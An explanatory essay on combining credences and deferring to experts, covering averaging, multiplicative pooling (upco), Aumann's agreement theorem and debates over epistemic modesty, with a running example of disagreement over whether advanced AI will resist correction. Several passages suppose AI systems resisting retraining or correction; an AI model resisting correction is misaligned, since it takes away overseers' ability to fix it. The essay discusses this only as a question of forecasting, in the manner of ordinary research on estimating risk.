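Two people who have read all the same papers are in roughly the same position as the friends with the restaurant bill. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that people who share their evidence should first pool their opinions about what it supports, then work out a credence in the claim itself. Suppose the papers, properly understood, support either 75% or 5%. A reader at 70% must then be about 93% sure that the answer is 75%, and an expert at 10% must be about 93% sure that it is 5%. Their odds on the higher figure are 13 to 1 and 1 to 13, respectively. If one person misreading the papers makes the other no more or less likely to do so, they can multiply these odds, which gives 1 to 1. Their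 shared credence is then 40%, halfway between 75% and 5%.

Averaging gives the right answer here only because both people are equally sure of their reading. If the papers supported either 90% or 5% instead, the reader would be 76% sure of the higher figure and the expert 94% sure of the lower one. The same calculation would give about 19%.

### Order and independence

Averaging also gives different results depending on the order in which one hears from people. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone at 30% who meets a peer at 50% and then another at 80%. This person averages to 40% after the first meeting and 60% after the second. Meeting the same peers in the opposite order leads to 55% and then 52.5%, and hearing from both at once leads to 53.3%. The geometric mean of the odds has the same problem, ending at 62% in the first order and 53% in the second. Upco gives 63% in either order because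 it multiplies the odds, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

A person could avoid the problem by averaging everyone's original opinions again after each meeting. But they would have to remember how many people had already influenced each of their opinions.

When people change their credence in one claim, they normally adjust their credences in related claims as well. For example, a reader might put the chance of a serious accident at 80% if AI resists correction and 10% if it does not. Lowering the credence in resistance from 70% to 21% then lowers the credence in an accident from 59% to 24%. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) prove the more general result that if people adjust their other beliefs in this way, upco is the only standard pooling rule under which the order in which they consult others never matters.

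The second fault is that averaging can link claims that everybody agrees are unrelated. Suppose someone is about to toss two bent coins. One observer gives each coin a 1/3 chance of landing heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both think the tosses are independent. Their credences in two heads are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. Both give heads followed by tails a credence of 2/9, or 4/18. Somebody who adopts the averages and then sees the first coin land heads will raise their credence in heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9, although neither observer would change theirs. With upco, each of the four possible outcomes gets a credence of 1/4, so the tosses remain independent.

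This example also shows that the result of averaging can depend on whether one hears an opinion before or after seeing other evidence. If the first observer saw the coin land heads and only then averaged opinions with the other observer about the second toss, the result would be 1/2 instead of 5/9.

A defender of averaging can fairly reply that if one of the two observers knows how the coins are bent, the first head is evidence that the observer who said 2/3 is the one who knows. A person who didn't know which observer to trust should then move to 5/9. Averaging is a mistake only for someone who thinks both observers have part of the truth.

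### When upco agrees with Bayes' rule

The simple update from 70% to 37% counted the expert's opinion only as a "no". To apply Bayes' rule to the expert's estimate of 10%, the reader would have to know how likely the expert would be to give exactly that number if the AI would resist correction, and how likely if it would not.

A perfect Bayesian would already have these probabilities for every number that every expert might give. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that with two claims and two other people, each of whom gives credences in multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000 combinations. Nobody has opinions that detailed, especially about an expert they have just met, so Upco is meant as a shortcut.

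Multiplying the reader's odds by the expert's gives exactly the Bayesian answer if the likelihoods have a simple form. Suppose the expert rounds to the nearest 10%, so there are eleven possible answers from 0% to 100%. If the claim is true, the probability of each answer is proportional to the answer itself, so the expert says 10% with probability 1/55 and 20% with probability 2/55. If the claim is false, the probability of each answer is proportional to one minus the answer, so the expert says 10% with probability 9/55. The likelihood ratio for an answer of 10% is therefore 1/55 divided by 9/55, or 1/9, which equals the expert's own odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's prior odds by this ratio.

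A cautious expert might seldom stray far from 50%, and so rarely say 10% whether the claim is true or false. The calculation still gives the same result if the expert is nine times as likely to say 10% when the claim is false as when it is true.

In effect, the reader has to believe that the expert's odds measure the strength of evidence the reader has not yet counted. This fits how Easwaran and colleagues use the word "peer", to mean somebody who has formed an opinion responsibly, probably from different evidence and reasoning. Most philosophers of disagreement use it to mean somebody with the same evidence.

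### Where the two people started

The expert's odds of 1 to 9 measure the strength of the expert's evidence only if the expert began at even odds, or 50%. Simple upco depends on this assumption, and it makes a large difference. Suppose that before looking into the question, the reader and the expert would both have put the probability at 20%. Assume also that each then found different evidence. The calculation goes as follows:

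1. A credence of 20% is odds of 1/4.
2. The reader went from 1/4 to 7/3, so the reader's evidence multiplied the odds by 28/3, or about 9.3.
3. The expert went from 1/4 to 1/9, so the expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 4/9.
4. Starting from 1/4 and applying both pieces of evidence gives 1/4 × 28/3 × 4/9 = 28/27.
5. Odds of 28 to 27 are a credence of 28/55, or about 51%.

The shorter version of this formula is

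combined odds = reader's odds × expert's odds ÷ starting odds

Simple upco leaves out the division. This makes no difference when the starting odds are 1, but otherwise, as Tammet and colleagues point out, it counts the starting probability twice. Including the division raises the result from 21% to 51%, because an expert who has gone from 20% to 10% has found only modest evidence against the claim, much less than one who has gone from 50% to 10%.

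| Both people started at | Expert's evidence multiplied the odds by | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 83% |
| 10% | 1 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.11 | 21% |
| 70% | 0.05 | 10% |

If both started at 10%, the expert has learned nothing that bears on the claim, and the reader should stay at 70%. If both started at 70%, the reader has learned nothing that bears on it and should adopt the expert's 10%. If both started at 5%, the expert has also become more worried, so the reader should go above 70%.

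The starting probability therefore matters more than the choice among the three formulas. A reader can ask the expert what they thought before working on the subject, though few people remember. For Easwaran and colleagues, the clearest case is one in which two people share everything they know, settle on a probability, and then gather more evidence separately. Hardly anyone who argues about AI risk has done this, but a reader can imitate it by basing the starting probability on everything that the reader and the expert both already knew and interpreted in the same way.

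### The person who says 50%

Simple upco has the odd consequence that hearing a credence of 50% never changes one's own, because 50% is odds of 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Suppose the expert at 10% hears from a colleague who has spent years on this question and puts the probability at 50%. Under simple upco the expert stays at 10%, and would stay there after hearing the same from ten more colleagues. Averaging would move the expert to 30% after the first conversation, which looks far more sensible.

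Easwaran and colleagues answer that the "break-even point", the credence that counts as no evidence either way, is 50% only by default, and that people can change it. In their example, friends planning a beach day in Southern California know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. A friend who puts the chance of sun on Saturday at 80% tells the others nothing new, but one who says 50% has probably seen a bad forecast. Likewise, if the expert and the colleague both started at 20%, the colleague's 50% is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the expert's credence from 10% to about 31%.

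The answer is correct, but people still have to find the break-even point, which depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone has no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells them it is either April 8th or April 9th, with equal probability. Applying simple upco to the question "Is it April 8th?" leaves that person at 1 in 365, which is absurd. Applying the rule to all 365 days at once fixes this, because the break-even point for each day is then far below 50%.

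It is less obvious what to do about AI. Someone might divide resistance to correction into open and secret resistance, which makes three possibilities including acceptance. If the reader and the expert each split their credence in resistance equally between the two kinds, upco gives 11% instead of 21%. Someone else might leave resistance whole and distinguish two reasons why an AI would accept correction. If each person splits their credence in acceptance equally between the two, upco gives 34%. The result changes even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Easwaran and colleagues say that this difficulty is closely related to an old problem about how to spread credence over possibilities when one knows nothing about them, and they do not claim to solve it. People who use upco without choosing a starting probability are still using one, and they may not have noticed which.

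### Giving an expert partial weight

A reader may think that the expert's opinion deserves some weight, but less than simple upco gives it. Easwaran and colleagues handle this by raising the expert's odds to a power:

combined odds = reader's odds × (expert's odds)^w

With a weight of one half, the expert's odds of 1/9 become their square root, 1/3. Multiplying by the reader's odds of 7/3 gives 7/9, or a probability of about 44%. A weight of 0 would leave the reader at 70%, and a weight of 2 would count the expert as two independent people and lower the reader's estimate to about 3%. The reader's own odds always keep a weight of 1, because otherwise the reader would have to change their mind just from considering their own opinion.

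If the starting probability was not 50%, the reader should apply the power to the strength of the expert's evidence, not to the expert's final odds. If the starting probability was 20%, for example, the expert's evidence has a ratio of 4/9, and its square root is 2/3. Multiplying the reader's odds by 2/3 lowers their probability from 70% to about 61%.

A reader needs a reason for choosing a weight of one half, because it is easy to pick a weight that gives a comfortable answer. One good reason would be that the expert exaggerates. Tammet and colleagues show that if a person's stated log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are k times too large, a weight of 1/k corrects the error exactly. A weight of one half is therefore right for an expert who says 10% when the evidence supports 25%, and 1% when it supports about 9%. A reader could check for this pattern in the expert's past forecasts. A reader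 might also reduce the weight if the expert relied partly on sources the reader has already counted.

A general doubt about whether the expert knows anything calls for a different formula. Suppose the reader thinks the expert's answers are equally likely to follow the simple pattern described earlier or to be random, with each of the eleven answers equally probable. An informed expert would say 10% with a probability of 1/55 if the claim is true and 9/55 if it is false. A random one would say it with a probability of 5/55 in both cases. Averaging the two gives 3/55 and 7/55, for a likelihood ratio of 3/7, so the reader drops from 70% to 50%.

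The gap between 50% and 44% is not large, but it widens as the expert's opinion becomes more extreme. If the expert answered 0%, the doubtful reader's odds could not fall below a third of what they were, because the answer might be random. Under the power rule, the same answer would take the reader to 0%, whatever the weight.

Weights above 1 are hard to justify. Suppose a reader at 50% gives a weight of 2 to an expert who says 80%. The formula moves the reader to 94%, well above the expert's own estimate. The reader would be assuming that the expert has underrated their own evidence, which is strange to infer from respect for the expert's judgment. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether anyone can design weights that avoid this problem.

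### Getting at the evidence behind an opinion

A reader would most like to have the evidence that led the expert to 10%. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, a preprint of *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Pettigrew and Weisberg work out when using upco is as good as having that evidence.

The main example is a coin of unknown bias. Two friends begin with no preference among the possible biases, and each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. If they average their opinions, they get a curve with two humps, one for a coin that favours tails and one for a coin that favours heads. But between them they have seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, which suggests the coin is about fair. If they multiply their opinions instead, they get exactly the curve they would have reached by seeing all 40 tosses.

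This works under two conditions. First, the opinions must be about hypotheses concerning chances, such as the coin's bias, and the two people's evidence must be independent given any one of those hypotheses. Second, the other person must have started with equal credence in every hypothesis, or one must know their starting credences and divide them out. If those are unknown, upco gives the result one would reach by multiplying the two people's starting credences together and then taking all the evidence into account. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be a sensible compromise when the other person's starting credences themselves reflect some insight.

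Some research on AI could meet these conditions. Two laboratories might each try to retrain a different set of models, then report their confidence in various hypotheses about how often a certain kind of training produces a model that resists. Multiplying their opinions would then combine their results. The reader and the expert, however, have each given a single number about one future system. Easwaran and colleagues show what can go wrong in such cases. Two people know that a coin is either fair or biased 2 to 1 towards heads, and each is 60% confident of heads on the next toss. Simple upco gives 69%, although both know that the chance of heads cannot be more than 67%. If they instead apply upco to their opinions about the bias, they get 62%, which is possible.

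Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider a layperson who has no evidence of their own and hears from two experts. The layperson would adopt either expert's credence on hearing from that expert alone, and plans to average the two credences if they differ. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that these plans are consistent only if the layperson is certain that the experts will never differ. Pettigrew and Weisberg cite a more recent proof by Zhang, which extends the result to every rule whose answer always lies strictly between the two experts' credences.

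The table of starting probabilities suggests why such rules fail. If everyone started at 5% and the experts are now at 70% and 10%, both have found evidence for the claim, and their combined evidence supports a credence above 70%. A rule whose result always falls between the two opinions can't produce that answer.

A layperson can use Upco to combine two experts' probabilities by dividing out the starting probability that all three shared. If the layperson and both experts started at 20%, and the experts then gathered separate evidence and reached 70% and 10%, the layperson should end up at 51%. The layperson's 20% counts only as the starting point because it rests on information that the experts also began with. The method is unsuitable if the experts started from a different probability or learned most of what they know from the same sources.

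### Why the two may never agree

If the reader and the expert both use the same unweighted formula, they arrive at the same credence. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, even without a formula, two people must have equal posteriors for an event if they have the same priors and their posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is a person's credence before they receive their own evidence, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

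The proof uses an imaginary outsider who has the same prior as the two people but knows only what is common knowledge between them. The outsider doesn't know exactly what evidence the first person has, but knows that it leads to that person's credence, say 70%. The outsider's credence is an average of the credences that each possible body of evidence would lead to, and these are all 70%, so the outsider's credence must be 70% too. By the same reasoning, it must also equal the second person's credence, so the two people must have the same credence.

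Common knowledge requires more than knowing each other's numbers. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which work like cards numbered 1 to 4. The claim is that a hidden card is either 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the card is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. Suppose the card is 1. Ann's credence in the claim is then 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Ben can't rule out card 3, and if it were card 3, Ann would not know whether Ben's credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ even though Ann and Ben each know the other's.

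The difference disappears once they talk. Ben announces 1/3, so everyone learns that the card is not the 4. Ann says that she is still at 1/2. If the card were the 3, she would now be at 0, so Ben rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

In Aumann's own illustration of such an exchange, two people each toss the same unfamiliar coin once. The one who gets heads assigns a credence of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and the one who gets tails assigns 1/3. When they compare credences, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, the same credences would be harder to interpret, because 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They might have to exchange revised credences repeatedly before they agreed.

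A later paper, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), replaces the shared prior and perfect rationality with a weaker assumption, a kind of calibration. Across all the occasions when a party replies to a given estimate with a given estimate of its own, it has to be right on average. Two parties who meet this condition over a long enough series of questions will agree to within five percentage points on 90% of them, after at most 4,000 exchanges on each. The parties learn the answer to each question before moving to the next, as a doctor and a diagnostic program might, but nobody has a long series of settled questions about whether AI systems more capable than people accept correction.

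Two people can agree without having combined what they know, a distinction *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) draws when it describes earlier agreement theorems. Suppose each person sees a different one of two fair coins after they are flipped, and the claim is that the coins match. Both people put the claim at 50%, so they already agree, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's credence. If they told each other which side they saw, they would know whether the claim is true.

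Disputes about AI seldom meet Aumann's conditions. A reader who finds the expert's 10% in a published survey knows the expert's credence, but the expert has never heard of the reader, so their credences are not common knowledge. Even if they met, each would have to trust that the other had reported their credence honestly and calculated it correctly from the evidence. Aumann thought that people who respect each other might still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic biases like those described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

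The shared prior is the most doubtful assumption. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. This is close to the uniqueness thesis, and permissivists would reject it. Without a shared prior, two people can still disagree after exchanging all their evidence. Suppose the reader started at 50% and the expert at 20%, and their own evidence has since moved them to 70% and 10%. If each fully accepts the other's evidence, the reader moves to 51% and the expert to 21%. Their odds still differ by a factor of four, as they did before either saw any evidence.

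## Disagreeing with someone who knows more

An expert who has worked on AI for years probably knows more about it than the reader at 70%, and even a small advantage matters a good deal when two people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly when one's own chance is about 80%. If the answer is yes or no and the two people's mistakes are independent, the more reliable person will be right and the other wrong on 18% of such questions (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse will happen on 8% (0.8 × 0.1). So they will disagree on 26% of the questions, and the more reliable person will be right in about 69% of those disagreements. With chances of 95% and 60%, the figure would be about 93%.

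Elga's equal weight view also covers disagreements between people of unequal ability, because it doesn't require one's chance of being right to be 50%. That chance is 31% in the first example and 7% in the second. One's own opinion counts for less as the gap in ability widens, but philosophers disagree about whether it should ever count for nothing.

### Evidence the expert has not seen

The simplest way to defer is to adopt the other person's number. Elga does this with his local weather forecaster: if her probability for rain is 60%, so is his. He calls an adviser whom one treats this way an "expert", which is a narrower use of the word than the ordinary one. If P stands for his credences, P′ for the adviser's and H for any claim about the weather, the rule is

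P(H, given that the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H)

Deferring like this assumes both that the forecaster has all of his information and that she judges it well. The first assumption can fail when the second holds. Suppose Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore it either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a "guru". If X is the information that he has and she lacks, the rule becomes

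P(H, given that the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H, given X)

Suppose the reader has seen unpublished trials in which a model resisted retraining, and the expert at 10% has not. The reader thinks the results are ten times as likely if general AI will resist correction as if it won't. The expert has watched many such results turn out to be flukes, and would say three times. A reader who treats the expert as a guru must let the expert decide how much the results matter. Using the expert's ratio raises the expert's odds from 1/9 to 1/3, or 25%, whereas using the reader's would give 53%. The easiest way to learn the expert's ratio is to show the expert the results.

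Elga thinks people should rarely defer completely. If his forecaster predicted snow, he would believe her, but if she predicted it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about which advisers are good.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher who works on knowledge and religion, defends a much stronger kind of deference. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarises her view that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons for believing or doubting a claim. She calls this pre-emption. It applies when someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the question out themselves. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's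 book of the same name, Baril lists the further condition that the reason must not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, one would have had the same reason to believe that. Elga denies this condition in the remark about eggplants.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time, a novice is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the authority will be right in six of every seven disagreements. A novice who always follows the authority will be right 90% of the time. A novice who weighs the two opinions, and so overrules the authority in one disagreement out of ten, will do worse, and will be right only 87% of the time if the exceptions are chosen no better than chance.

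Zagzebski also uses an experiment with rats, which Lackey (2018) recounts in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

A person may also be biased in how they weigh an expert's opinion against their own. Lackey imagines knowing that she is bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own impression, she may rely on the prejudices that made her need help.

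She nevertheless rejects pre-emption. A person can follow an authority every time because its word outweighs their other reasons, without it replacing those reasons. One better policy is to follow the authority except when they know it is wrong, which requires keeping their own reasons available.

Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She allows that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because the patient is more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey replies that the patient is then weighing the advice against other beliefs. The advice seems outrageous only in light of what else the patient knows about pills, and pre-emption was supposed to set that knowledge aside. Some people also never find their authority's claims outrageous, because the authority's own community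 taught them how to judge. Lackey's example is someone raised among white supremacists, whose racist beliefs would survive that person's most conscientious reflection.

Letting novices overrule an expert when they feel certain helps only if their certainty is a good guide to when the expert is wrong. In Raz's example, overruling the authority helps only when the novice can pick out disagreements in which the authority is wrong more than half the time, but people who feel sure that an expert is talking nonsense have often failed to understand the expert. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that once an expert has given a verdict, laypeople should not use their own reasons from within the expert's field, even if the verdict strikes them as outrageous. In his later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, he tries to combine this view with some rational scrutiny of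 experts by laypeople.

Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Jurors do this when each side calls its own forensic scientist. One objection is that a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue has nothing to weigh the testimony against. Lackey answers that the juror may still have plenty of evidence about the scientist's reliability, and can give the testimony so much weight that believing it is almost automatic. She adds that people who simply defer to an authority have little evidence of their own if they later stop trusting it, because they had no reason to collect any.

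When an expert is far more reliable than a layperson, both views recommend nearly the same belief. They differ more about AI risk, because Raz's argument depends on the authority making fewer mistakes on the relevant kind of question. A patient can infer this about a doctor from thousands of past diagnoses, but nobody has a comparable record on whether AI systems more capable than people accept correction. So the reader should consider the expert's 10% estimate alongside their own reasons, perhaps giving it a lot of weight, but the case for letting it replace those reasons is weak.

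### The argument for modesty

Gregory Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks when he wrote *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), reaches a conclusion close to Zagzebski's without any theory of authority. He argues in four steps that what people believe should depend almost entirely on what their peers and superiors believe, with their own conviction counting for no more than one peer's.

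1. Adam and Beatrice are peers who argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam ends at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider called Oliver, who knows only these numbers and that the two are peers, should say 60%.
2. Adam has no better reason than Oliver to think that Adam is the one who judged correctly, so he should say 60% too. His thoughts about the shape of the leaves don't entitle him to more. They are already included in his 80%, and he would be counting them twice.
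3. More peers make the case stronger, because independent errors tend to cancel. The average of a hundred unbiased guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of a single guess.
4. On most subjects there are people who have studied for years and know far more. Lewis compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock. Nobody who can see the clock should adjust its reading towards the sundial's.

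Lewis concedes that a simple average has technical faults, but the argument needs only some rule that treats peers alike. The second step is more doubtful, because Kelly's total evidence view would let Adam count the leaves, which Oliver hasn't seen, as well as the two opinions. Lewis answers that if Adam and Beatrice leaned towards their own views in thousands of such disputes, Oliver could make money by betting against both of them.

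Much of the essay is about the excuses people give for trusting themselves. A student who has taken one economics course may think it obvious that a minimum wage costs low-paid workers their jobs. Lewis cites a poll of 38 economists who were fairly evenly divided on this, though all of them must have known the introductory argument. Other people dismiss the experts as biased. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are ideological doesn't help an amateur who is just as ideological and knows less economics. A person with new evidence should believe what the experts would believe after seeing it, with some discount because people are fond of their own discoveries. This is very close to treating the experts as Elga's gurus.

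### The argument against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky opposes modesty of this kind in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when people can expect to do better than the experts and institutions around them. He still accepts some deference. He expects physicists to know more about photons than he does, and he became reluctant to disagree with a colleague, Anna Salamon, after a long dispute over how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. She turned out to be right, even though his usual ways of judging who was thinking more clearly had favoured him.

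His argument begins with how someone would design a mind that was bound to have flaws. It should spend most of its time thinking about the world and less on how reliable it and other minds are. It should judge reliability as it judges anything else, by making predictions and correcting them when people turn out to be more or less accurate than expected. Such a mind would often defer to others but would need no special rule about modesty.

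Yudkowsky then appeals to the principle that a good reasoner uses all the available evidence, including evidence about oneself, such as years of practice at correcting known biases. He thinks modesty requires people to ignore that evidence, classify themselves only as people who think their own reasoning is good, and assume they are about as reliable as the average member of that group, which includes every crank.

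How confident someone should be in a belief about themselves isn't simply the share of people with that belief who are right. Most people who are dreaming don't realise it, and perhaps a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur during sleep. By this rule, everyone who feels awake should be only 67% confident that they are. A superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, because so far everyone who believed themselves far more intelligent than a human being has been wrong.

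Defenders of modesty often ask what would stop a crackpot from claiming the same exemption. Yudkowsky replies that nothing would, because people can misuse any verbal rule, and crackpots would ignore a rule of modesty anyway. He also says he has not seen modest people outperform others.

Yudkowsky's example of dreaming refutes the rule he describes, but Lewis doesn't quite hold that rule. Lewis gives more weight to people who are better placed to judge, and someone who is awake can say how they are better placed than a dreamer. The two men disagree about who should assess such claims. Yudkowsky lets people assess their own, provided they are as strict with themselves as with others. Lewis asks whether an outsider who knew the same facts about both parties would agree. His test is safer for most people, because it is easy to believe that one is unusually rational. But it can wrongly reject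 a real advantage that is hard for outsiders to see.

Lewis says the people with the best reputations for correctly defying experts beat chance but are still wrong more often than not. Neither he nor Yudkowsky backs up his impression with a systematic count.

Yudkowsky's hardest question is why modest people don't believe in God, since most people do. Lewis puts the probability of theism at about 10%. He discounts the number of believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and he discounts the many theists among philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These may be good reasons, but they are his own judgments about a contested subject, and a theist could choose different experts and discount them differently. Lewis admits that working out whom to defer to can start to look like judging the question itself. Modesty therefore requires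 judging the people who make claims instead of the claims themselves. That helps in medicine, where it is much easier to recognise a good doctor than to diagnose a disease, but it helps less in AI, where it is hard even to say who counts as an expert.

### When the experts are split

Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the experts on a question, believe their answer if they agree, and "have little confidence in any answer" if they don't. The advice about disagreement is difficult to apply to a yes-or-no question. A person can't have little confidence both that AI will cause a catastrophe and that it won't, because the two credences must add up to 100%. The advice can only mean keeping both somewhere near 50%, which is an alarming probability for a catastrophe.

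*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a forum essay by a doctoral student researching these risks, shows how wide a person's range of estimates can become. The student noticed that people who were at least as clever and knew more still disagreed, and that the student's own opinion kept changing with the student's latest reading. The essay gives a 5% to 95% chance of AI at or above human level within 10 to 40 years and, given such AI, a 0.1% to 95% chance of a permanent catastrophe.

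Multiplying the two lower figures gives a 1 in 20,000 chance that such AI arrives in that period and causes a catastrophe. The two upper figures give about 90%. At 90%, a reliable precaution is worth taking if the harm is slightly more than its cost, but at 1 in 20,000 the harm has to be more than 20,000 times the cost. A cheap precaution against human extinction could be worth taking at either probability, but the range is too wide to settle whether an expensive one is.

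A modest reader can use a formula to combine opinions, but the formulas disagree. Suppose 50 experts put the risk at 90% and another 50 put it at 10%. A reader at 70% who averages all 101 opinions ends at just over 50%. A reader who uses simple upco, which multiplies everyone's odds together, stays at 70%, because the experts' odds of 9 and 1/9 cancel out. If the reader has evidence that none of the experts had, upco is right, because the experts are evenly split and the extra evidence favors one side. But if the reader reached 70% by reading the same papers as the experts, half of the experts leaned the wrong way after reading them. The experts did no better than chance on this question, so a reader with less expertise has little reason to expect to do better and should be near 50%.

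The student also looked for ways to learn from a split among experts. One expert who had clearly considered the other side's arguments would count for a lot, especially if they disagreed with their close colleagues. An argument about AI itself would count for little unless it came with an explanation of why the experts on the other side had not properly considered it. The student gave particular weight to concessions, and the upper figures in the essay are so high largely because many sceptics about AI risk seemed to accept much of what the people warning about it said. Lewis also suggests that if members of one group tend to change sides after talking to the other, a modest outsider should follow them.

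In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the disagreement among experts as evidence that the field is immature. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, but Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts in a mature technical field don't differ so much about what a machine will do. Immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work, so the same ignorance in AI should worry people.

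This is a good reply to anyone who takes the lack of consensus as a sign of safety. But as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, it doesn't show that the danger is great, because a field too immature to show that its systems will be safe may also be too immature to show that they will be lethal. By the conservation of expected evidence, a split among experts should raise a reader's estimate of the danger if they expected experts to agree that AI is safe, and lower it if they expected experts to agree that AI is dangerous.

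Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves, and Lackey's account of experts as advisers supports this advice. Pre-emption gives a layperson no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other, but if they are treated as advisers, their disagreement gives the layperson more evidence to weigh. Lackey adds that a layperson who can't tell which expert is right can still tell which one explains the issues clearly and listens to objections. These qualities are useful in an adviser, but an expert who has them can still be wrong.

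Others doubt that laypeople should judge at all. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts, and Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, blames part of the current distrust of experts on the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking. Reading the arguments is still worthwhile, if only because a reader can discover that one camp has never answered the other's main point. But a reader who comes away 95% confident should be able to explain why so many better-informed people read the same arguments and were not persuaded.

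### Keeping two numbers

Someone who defers still has an opinion of their own. Lewis recommends keeping track of both the credence a person would have from the arguments alone (their own impression) and the credence they have after taking everyone else's views into account. A reader's own impression might be 70% and their final credence 40%. They should act on the 40%, but the 70% is usually more useful to other people.

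Lewis shows why by adding a third person, Charlie, to the dispute about the oak. Adam is at 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's own impressions are both 40%, so the average is 53%. Suppose Beatrice has already averaged her opinion with Adam's and announces only the result, 60%. Charlie then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

Counting an expert twice causes a larger error when odds are multiplied. Suppose the reader combines their own 70% with the expert's 10% by simple upco, which multiplies the odds, and reports only the result, 21%. A friend who starts at 50% hears the 21% from the reader and the 10% from the expert, and multiplies the odds again. The friend ends at 2.8%, having counted the expert twice. If the reader had reported 70%, the friend would have ended at 21%.

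The loss from deferring grows with the size of the group. A comment on the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each announcing a mixture of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more they defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the true weight. If people base their guesses 90% on the crowd's average, the first person's guess still makes up about 66% of the average after a hundred people have spoken, compared with 1% if nobody defers. Yet each person's guess is more accurate, on average, when they defer than when they rely on their own observation alone, so individuals have no reason to stop deferring.

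A group whose members only defer also stops finding things out. Somebody has to build models, run experiments and follow up ideas that are probably wrong, or nobody will discover where the experts are mistaken. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of the economy because he thinks this helps nudge the profession towards the truth. Sumner says that if he were dictator, he should still carry out the policy most economists favour.

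Few people may be able to think like this. Lewis suspects that researchers who make great discoveries often have to be overconfident, because it is hard to spend a career on an idea they expect to fail. The two numbers are also hard to separate, since someone who already knows what Hinton and LeCun think can't easily say what they would have concluded on their own. Readers who want to know their own impression can write it down before they ask anyone else.

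## Whether experts on narrow AI are experts on general AI

In the early 2010s, a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, wrote to AI researchers to ask about the risks and posted their answers. Several expected things to be fine. One commenter gave their opinion almost no weight because most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. The commenter called narrow AI "a completely different subject" from general AI, and thought that experts often overestimate how much they know about neighbouring subjects.

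The same commenter suggested that the researchers' confidence might even be bad news, because people who don't believe in a threat are less likely to prevent it. Someone else objected that this broke the conservation of expected evidence, the rule that if one answer would raise an estimate, the opposite answer must lower it. The objector said a person could be depressed by hearing either that everyone will die or that everything will be fine, but not by both. The first commenter replied that they had only claimed to find the reassurance depressing, and would be slightly encouraged if the researchers admitted more risk.

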